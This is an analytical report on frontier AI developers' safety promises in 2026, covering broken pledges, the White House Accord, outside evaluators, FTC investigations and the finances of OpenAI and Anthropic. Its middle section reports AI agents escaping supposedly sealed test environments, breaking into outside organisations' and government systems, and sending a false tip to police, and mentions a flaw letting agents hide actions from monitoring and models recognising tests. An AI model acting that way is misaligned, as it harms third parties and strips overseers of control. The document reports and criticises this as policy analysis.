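If breaking a promise costs a company almost nothing, the defection test predicts that it will keep mainly the promises that benefit it anyway. The scores from Wang and colleagues fit this fairly well:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
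| State which uses are inappropriate | 15 of 16 |
| Test models internally for dangerous behaviour | 7 of 16 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
| Test for every danger the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Reporting what a model can do is close to advertising. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Thorough testing, by contrast, needs experts, can delay a launch, and may produce results that embarrass the company.

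Companies also neglected some promises that are inexpensive for a large company to keep. Half showed no sign of rewarding people who report flaws, and none earned the point for helping the public understand AI. This neglect makes more sense if the companies expected to gain nothing by keeping these promises and lose nothing by ignoring them, because even a small cost would then outweigh the benefit.

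OpenAI's promise to its own safety researchers was much more expensive to keep. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would work for four years on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Computing power was scarce, and the company's products needed it too. Several people familiar with the team told reporters in 2024 that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after setting it up, and Rost notes that no accountability mechanism was triggered.

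Google dropped a promise after the disadvantages of keeping it had grown. In 2018, after employees protested about a military contract, it said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that pledge in early 2025 and, according to Wildeford, cited competition and world politics as reasons.

Developers have kept some expensive promises, however. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people build chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the stricter protections that its policy required. These took staff time and computing power, and would sometimes block harmless requests. But Anthropic could still release the model with the protections in place, while a pause would have stopped it from selling a better model. A company can keep an expensive promise if doing so does not threaten its place in the market.

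These are only a handful of cases. Journalists watch the most demanding promises most closely, so companies may have broken less demanding ones without anybody noticing.

### Whether an open revision is defection

A company that revises a promise openly has a reasonable defence, because a rule written in 2023 may be useless or harmful by 2026. The Seoul commitments explicitly let companies change their approach if they explain why, so neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's new policy clearly breached them. Publishing the change also gives customers, employees and legislators a chance to respond, which they would not have if the company left the old promise on its website and ignored it.

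But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing is expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, outsiders should not have relied on it. A company that breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so has defected, even if it does so openly. OpenAI's clause weakened its promise but did not break it, because the company announced in advance when it might lower its safeguards.

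Anthropic's case is harder to judge. The company withdrew a pledge that had no general exception for competition, and it gave competition as a main reason. This was defection if the company was protecting its sales, but if it sincerely believed that pausing while competitors continued would increase the danger, it was correcting a mistake, even though the correction was also profitable. Either motive would have led to the same policy, so it is hard for outsiders to reward honest revisions and punish defections.

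The defection test does suggest what the company expected to lose. A firm might break a promise in secret without being caught, but if it announces the change, it will face whatever loss follows. Suppose that a six-month pause would cost a developer $5 billion in sales, and that dropping the pledge would cost it $500 million because some customers and staff would leave. It would drop the pledge openly, and would have no reason to hide the decision unless secrecy were likely to save it more than a later scandal would cost. Laws that penalise a developer for breaking its published framework give it another reason to revise openly, because it can avoid the penalty by changing the framework first.

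Anthropic does not seem to have lost standing relative to other developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Its safety index still ranked Anthropic first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index covers much more than the pledge to pause, but customers and job applicants who want the most careful developer can only choose among those that exist, so a company can weaken its promises and keep its reputation as long as its competitors look worse.

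## AI developers from July to December 2026: breaches, pauses and the White House Accord

Most of the promises AI developers broke before the summer of 2026 concerned reports and procedures, and it was hard to identify anyone they had harmed by doing so. In July, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks largely by itself, using software tools.) By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed many more incidents and paused some of their training, and six companies had signed an agreement on safety controls at the White House. The law seems to have required little of this, so these months help show how developers regulate themselves after something has visibly gone wrong.

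### Breaches and disclosures

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, reported the first intrusion on 16 July. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was still in development, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an environment it believed was isolated. The models gained access to a limited amount of Hugging Face's data and several accounts.

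On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and had entered the systems of outside organisations (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) revealed that two outside partners testing its models had also seen them go beyond the limits of the tests.

Later incidents involved governments. OpenAI's agents had spent months probing official databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, according to the newsletter AI Central. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a police website in Philadelphia, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by KSL. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes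 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI had little choice about the first disclosure, because the victim had already made the attack public. The companies had more choice about later disclosures, but by then journalists and officials were looking for further incidents, which made concealment riskier. A company that discloses an incident early at least avoids being accused of a cover-up.

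Most of the known incidents involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published a good deal about their own failures. Outsiders cannot tell whether other developers' agents behaved better or those developers looked less carefully for problems.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Anthropic followed on 31 August with a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments.

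| What stopped | For how long | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training of models for release | Two weeks in August | Resumed |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| All training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Apparently still unreleased |
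| Outside tests of hacking ability at Anthropic | Not stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably resumed |

A company might stop work because it is willing to give up profit to reduce a danger, because it has a fault to repair, or because it fears government action if it continues. Its public statement would probably sound the same in all three cases. The timing of each decision and the reason the company gave for resuming are better evidence of its motive.

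OpenAI seems to have paused training in September mostly to repair its security. It stopped after a research model gained limited access to the internet, then set teams of agents to attack its defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and restarted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that this took 11 days. But OpenAI stopped all its most capable models, when it could have stopped only the one that had gained internet access.

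The August pause also followed a breach, but it changed more about how OpenAI works. The company kept its largest run on hold while it trained smaller models to test new safeguards. It also extended its monitoring of agents, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. OpenAI will still need that extra computing power after the pause ends, so the monitoring is better evidence of a change in priorities than the lost fortnight.

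Fear of government action may have influenced AI developers in August. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most capable models before release. On 4 August the White House discussed these reviews with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). By late September a federal law had become less likely because Trump was promising never to stifle AI, but federal investigators and state attorneys general remained a threat to the companies.

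The shelved release looks most like self-restraint. OpenAI's own tests had found the problem, and the company could have kept quiet and sold the model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." But a purely selfish company could have made the same decision. Customers who gave the agent access to their own systems might soon have discovered that it exceeded its instructions, and after a summer of break-ins, another one would have been far more damaging than the first.

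Anthropic halted outside hacking tests in direct response to its incidents, which had happened during such tests. The halt also had a downside for safety, because a company learns less about what its models can do when it tests them less.

The two OpenAI pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. That is a sacrifice in a fast-moving industry, but a six-month pause would be about seven times as long. We can't tell from these cases whether a developer would stop for that long while a competitor overtook it.

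Outsiders also had to take much of the repair work on trust. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in production, but they had not verified the fixes.

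### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

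The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each expect to lose $3 billion from an accident if both race. If both slowed down, each would lose only $1 billion in delayed sales. If only one slowed down, it would lose $5 billion and its competitor would gain $1 billion. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and each expects to lose $3 billion. The signatories acknowledged that no developer could afford to slow down alone.

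Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so it was partly a statement of company policy. The statement was easy to make because it committed neither company to anything, but even a selfish company in a prisoner's dilemma should want an outsider to make everybody slow down.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on safety could catch up. He gave two main reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research itself, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents might do. Within six to 12 months, he warned, more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

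1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models and training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

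The first step would make the second easier, because a developer is more likely to slow down if somebody trustworthy can confirm that its competitors have too. Amodei accepts that some agreements between competitors would need government help to be legal. Antitrust law also limited what earlier industry bodies could do, but none of them tried to agree on how fast their members should improve their products.

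Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but promised nothing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. An industry-wide slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and it still made no promise to slow down alone. Its only firm commitment was to admit the evaluators.

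In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other developers copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that the practices it wants them to copy are still inadequate.

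### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business. An evaluator with such ties may lose more by annoying its client than by missing a danger.

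On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

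OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives many of the terms. The two companies' arrangements differ considerably:

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
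| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Excludes the company's other training runs |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal models |
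| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo finds independent evidence for it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

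None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Amodei's plan made a central job of the evaluators. thezvi welcomes the arrangement as a start but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge, both for this reason and because access is brief and restricted. Three former OpenAI safety researchers agree. They know the company well but may have a grievance, since OpenAI fired them in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information.

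Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A company that controls who inspects it and whom they may question has considerable influence over how likely it is to be caught breaking its rules.

Even an evaluator with complete freedom might miss a serious problem. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators also have no long record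 to compare a new AI model against, whereas nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with similar plants.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

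The Accord is 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
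3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, it creates no legal duty or penalty and assigns no agency to supervise it. The Accord names no auditors and does not specify how independent or qualified they must be. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and need not publish the auditors' reports. The Accord does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

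The third layer is the main advance on the 2023 White House commitments, which did not require companies to hire an auditor. But the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar task, and their audits had no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

The fourth layer may have more effect on individuals. Once an auditor has warned a board committee in writing, its directors will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. Directors also have the authority to delay a launch, which an internal safety team may lack.

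Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Accord gives them no power to do that. Its signatories have promised only to meet, whereas members of the New York Clearing House could inspect and expel one another. The AI companies also compete for the same customers, so they have more reason than nuclear utilities had to keep each other's inspectors out.

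### The December timetable

For two months the Accord had no deadlines, so nobody could say that a company was late. On 3 December the White House announced dates after members of its AI task force had met the signatories. As CNA (2026) reported, these are:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
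| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for their internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The last item is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting by that date. The order is also odd, since each company is to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Hiring the auditor first could be useful if it helps write demanding standards, though it would then be auditing its own work.

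OpenAI says that its November agreements with evaluators support its commitments under the Accord, so it may count them towards the first deadline. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The Seoul deadline also had no penalty, but it still seems to have prompted some companies to act. A late company will at least be easy to notice, because there are only six signatories and the White House set the date.

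### Support, and demands for binding law

Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised it for letting companies change their controls as the technology changes. Cato also thinks that an auditor may discover a bad process before it causes harm, and that public promises give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, something to enforce. But it worries that the Accord leaves the government's powers undefined, so officials could punish a company arbitrarily.

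David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom. He argued that the companies now release new generations of models within weeks of each other, which leaves little time to correct mistakes. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, pointed out that the 2023 commitments had more specific guidelines for tests and public reports than the Accord did. She thinks self-regulation has consistently failed to make AI companies obey even existing law.

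Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of developers' decisions (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The defection test supports his argument, since a developer that pays for little of the harm it causes has too little to lose by breaking its own rules.

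The Accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Mondaq's analysis suggests that Congress could require the four layers and let regulators set minimum standards for auditors. The Accord could then serve as the basis for a law, but it could also delay one if the companies do just enough to head it off, as firms do in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model.

AI Central makes a different objection. The large developers already have safety teams, outside evaluators and some board oversight, so the Accord requires them to change little. If Congress later copies it into law, smaller companies and developers of freely available models will have to set all this up from scratch, while the signatories will already comply with the rules they wrote.

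The Clearing House's large members used its rules against competitors, which is a good reason to take this concern seriously. But a voluntary agreement that binds only its signatories does not yet exclude anyone. AI Central also regards the companies' earlier demands for strict binding rules as an attempt to shut out competitors. If both strict and weak rules count as evidence of the same plan, the companies could hardly have done anything to disprove it. Cato concludes more modestly that smaller companies had no say in standards that may eventually govern them. Congress could deal with part of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

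### The Federal Trade Commission investigates

On 30 September, a day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer. On 14 October it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The commission reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath.

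These powers are much stronger than those of METR or Apollo, which see only what a developer agrees to show them. AI Central reports that the FTC plans to demand evidence from METR too, and developers may be less willing to confide in evaluators whose files could reach the government. The nuclear industry makes much the same argument for keeping INPO's reports secret.

It is hard to predict how far the commission will go. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in hacking tests cause harm. He has also described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump appointed him in October to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Engadget's *FTC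 subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the group as more concerned with keeping American companies ahead than with regulating them.

States have moved faster than the FTC. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The FTC does not appear to have brought charges or reached a settlement by early December. Its latest known step is the October subpoenas.

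## What frontier AI developers stand to lose

On 18 November 2026, while the FTC's investigation was still open, investors agreed to buy shares in Anthropic at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI raised money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, so either developer could lose far more than Boeing did. That gives both a strong reason to be careful, but they can also gain a great deal by moving quickly, and much of their value rests on the belief that they will.

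### What a month's lead is worth

A developer that skips a month of promised safety tests gets its model to customers a month sooner. Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of what that could be worth. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If a month's delay pushed this growth back by a month, Anthropic would collect about $10 billion less over the following year. The real loss would probably be smaller, because existing models would keep attracting customers during the delay.

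Suppose exposure would cut the company's value by a tenth, or $150 billion. If the loss came at once, skipping the tests would pay only when the chance of exposure was below 6.7%.

A company gains more by breaking the rules when a competitor has already broken them. In *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, Polyak and Zdyrski (2026) model drug companies racing to bring a medicine to market. If only one company follows the rules, it pays for compliance and also loses the advantage of being first. If compliance costs $1 billion and coming second costs another $4 billion, a company saves $1 billion by cheating against an honest competitor and $5 billion by cheating against a dishonest one. The expected penalty must therefore be five times as large to deter cheating when the competitor is dishonest.

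AI developers face a similar problem. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

### Customers, staff and freedom from regulation

Most of Anthropic's valuation is an estimate of future profits, so it resembles a bank's franchise value. Business customers could destroy that value fastest by leaving. The company had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, but a large part of its revenue comes from a few, including SpaceX and Microsoft, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

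Stephen Maurer expects self-governance to work where customers are big, suppliers have high fixed costs and margins are thin. Anthropic fits this fairly well. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, and it has committed nearly $900 billion to computing. It would find it hard to refuse a few large customers who insisted on safety. But some of its largest customers are also competitors, and they may leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta, for example, has been trying to use Claude less as it builds more of its own AI.

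Anthropic has also given some indemnities, or promises to cover other companies' losses, without a limit (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). These give it a strong reason to protect the companies that hold them, but they do nothing for people outside the contract.

Employees can leave too, and researchers with rare skills are hard to replace. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*). He left the industry. One departure does little harm to a company of about 5,300 people, and staff who think every leading developer is reckless have no safer competitor to join. Resignations would be a serious threat only if many employees left together.

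Regulation could also lower the companies' valuations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that investors became more pessimistic about AI partly because the November midterm elections might bring new obstacles to building data centres. Political risk therefore already affects how much the developers can raise.

It is less clear how much of any loss would fall on the people in charge. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This control lets them refuse other shareholders' demands to move faster, but it also prevents those shareholders from voting them out for taking too much risk. Dario Amodei sold more than $280 million of shares a day after trading began, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*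 (2026). If a scandal later lowered the share price, the fall would not reduce his proceeds from that sale, though the sale does not show how much he still has at stake.

### Whether the summer's incidents cost them anything

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and both companies disclosed further incidents over the following months. Their main financial figures went up anyway:

| Measure | Before the incidents | After the first incidents | Reliability |
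|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation | $965bn, by 1 June | $1.5tn, 18 November | Price paid by investors |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $47bn, late May | $81bn, 31 October | Company's own measure |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $11.5bn, second quarter | $17.0bn, third quarter | Company accounts, probably unaudited |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852bn, March | $1.25tn, November | Unnamed sources |
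| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | About $6.7bn, second quarter | About $10bn, third quarter | Unaudited, from press reports |

The earlier figures for Anthropic's valuation and annualised revenue come from *Anthropic confidentially files to go public* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026). The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays American press reports. American rules require a company that goes public to have its annual accounts audited, but not its quarterly ones.

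OpenAI even gained ground with business customers. In September, its GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's dealings with those customers, and the studies of share prices found that investors rarely punish firms for harming third parties.

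Growth after an incident does not rule out a penalty, because the companies might have grown faster without the incident. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. If it would otherwise have risen by 60%, the incidents cost the company $1.5 billion in one quarter, and the loss would not appear in its accounts. Customers may also have stayed only because they had signed long contracts or because both leading developers had incidents. Lawsuits and new rules could still impose costs later.

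Anthropic's growth did slow that quarter. thezvi attributes this mainly to models that customers disliked, worries about how Anthropic retained their data, and a stronger product from OpenAI. That explanation is plausible, but neither company has published figures that would separate those causes from lost trust.

The shortfalls in valuation are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI had hoped for $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion. People familiar with Anthropic's plans had earlier mentioned $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, and some of them said that the hacking incidents did not seem to have discouraged investors (The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026)). Press reports attribute the lower prices to a general fall in technology shares. Anthropic's own shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion,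 and were trading at about $82 five days later. A swing that large, for reasons unrelated to safety, could hide a penalty of many billions of dollars.

OpenAI's postponed listing is the clearest candidate for a visible cost. Sam Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, as CNA reported in *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). OpenAI then had to raise money privately in a falling market, and it had raised $15 billion of the $30 billion or more it first wanted. But OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and might have postponed its listing anyway.

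Future incidents should be easier to study. Neither company had publicly traded shares in July, so researchers could not measure how much investors expected the news to cost each company. They can now measure this for Anthropic, as long as no other news arrives at the same time.

### What outsiders can see, and how late

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes AI development as highly opaque, with little public information about how companies test their models or decide what is safe. It cites an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. Regulators would have trouble seeing what happened during that time.

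A public listing helps a little, because the law requires a company to disclose risks that matter to its shareholders. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic also gave no figure for its safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power during one week in July.

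A developer may not know that its model is dangerous. Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can judge their safety. However much it has to lose, a company with unreliable tests could underestimate a danger, as Boeing's engineers did.

Some dangers may appear long after release. Models can develop unexpected abilities in training that nobody notices until customers are using the models. AI systems that help build their successors may also pass on faults that are hard to find, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). At a discount rate of 10% a year, the 6.7% threshold for skipping safety tests rises to 8.9% if the loss comes after three years, and to 14% if it comes after eight.

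### A valuation that depends on speed

A company valued at a trillion dollars has a lot to protect, but that valuation can also make caution more expensive. An investment manager at Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, told reporters that he expected most of the value in AI to go to "whoever is at the frontier". If other investors agree, a developer that stops for six months to make a model safer could lose part of its valuation, as could one that causes an accident.

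thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it does not achieve this. Deliberate slowness would therefore undermine the plan that investors have paid for. In the defection test, such a company has a large L, but a large g as well.

High valuations also let developers take larger financial risks, much as profitable banks could borrow more to expand their riskier businesses. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in its listing, including extra shares taken up by the banks handling it, and has promised much of its future revenue to computing suppliers. If its commitments of nearly $900 billion were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Those costs are largely fixed, while customers pay according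 to how much they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash.

OpenAI is under more immediate pressure. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, a figure it had once projected for 2028, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026). After those two years, about $37 billion would remain of the $122 billion it raised in March, plus the $15 billion it raised in November. An earlier company forecast, seen by the Financial Times, put total cash use from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Together, these figures imply cash use of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, so OpenAI will probably have to persuade investors to put in much more money by 2028. None of these figures comes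 from audited accounts.

The savings institutions that gambled in the 1980s had almost nothing left to lose, whereas OpenAI's owners have more than a trillion dollars, at least on paper. The comparison would fit better if OpenAI fell behind. A struggling developer worth $20 billion might be able to rush out a model that has a 20% chance of raising its value to $200 billion and an 80% chance of ruining it. The average outcome is $40 billion, so its owners would take the gamble. Owners of a company worth $1.25 trillion would refuse it. But a highly valued company that spends far more than it earns can quickly become a struggling one, because its value depends on investors continuing to fund it.

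Anthropic is further from that position. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

### Models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) worked out how careful competing teams would be if the first to build a powerful AI won the whole prize. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

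The result also depends on what they call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a competitor to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a competitor's victory no better than a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice is:

precautions = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes precautions of 0.4, it will win safely 40% of the time. Its competitor values a safe win by the leader at half a win of its own, so letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the competitor. To overtake, the competitor would have to cut its own precautions below 0.2 and would then win safely less than 20% of the time, so it has no reason to try. If the leader took precautions above 0.4, the competitor would do better by overtaking it.

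| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
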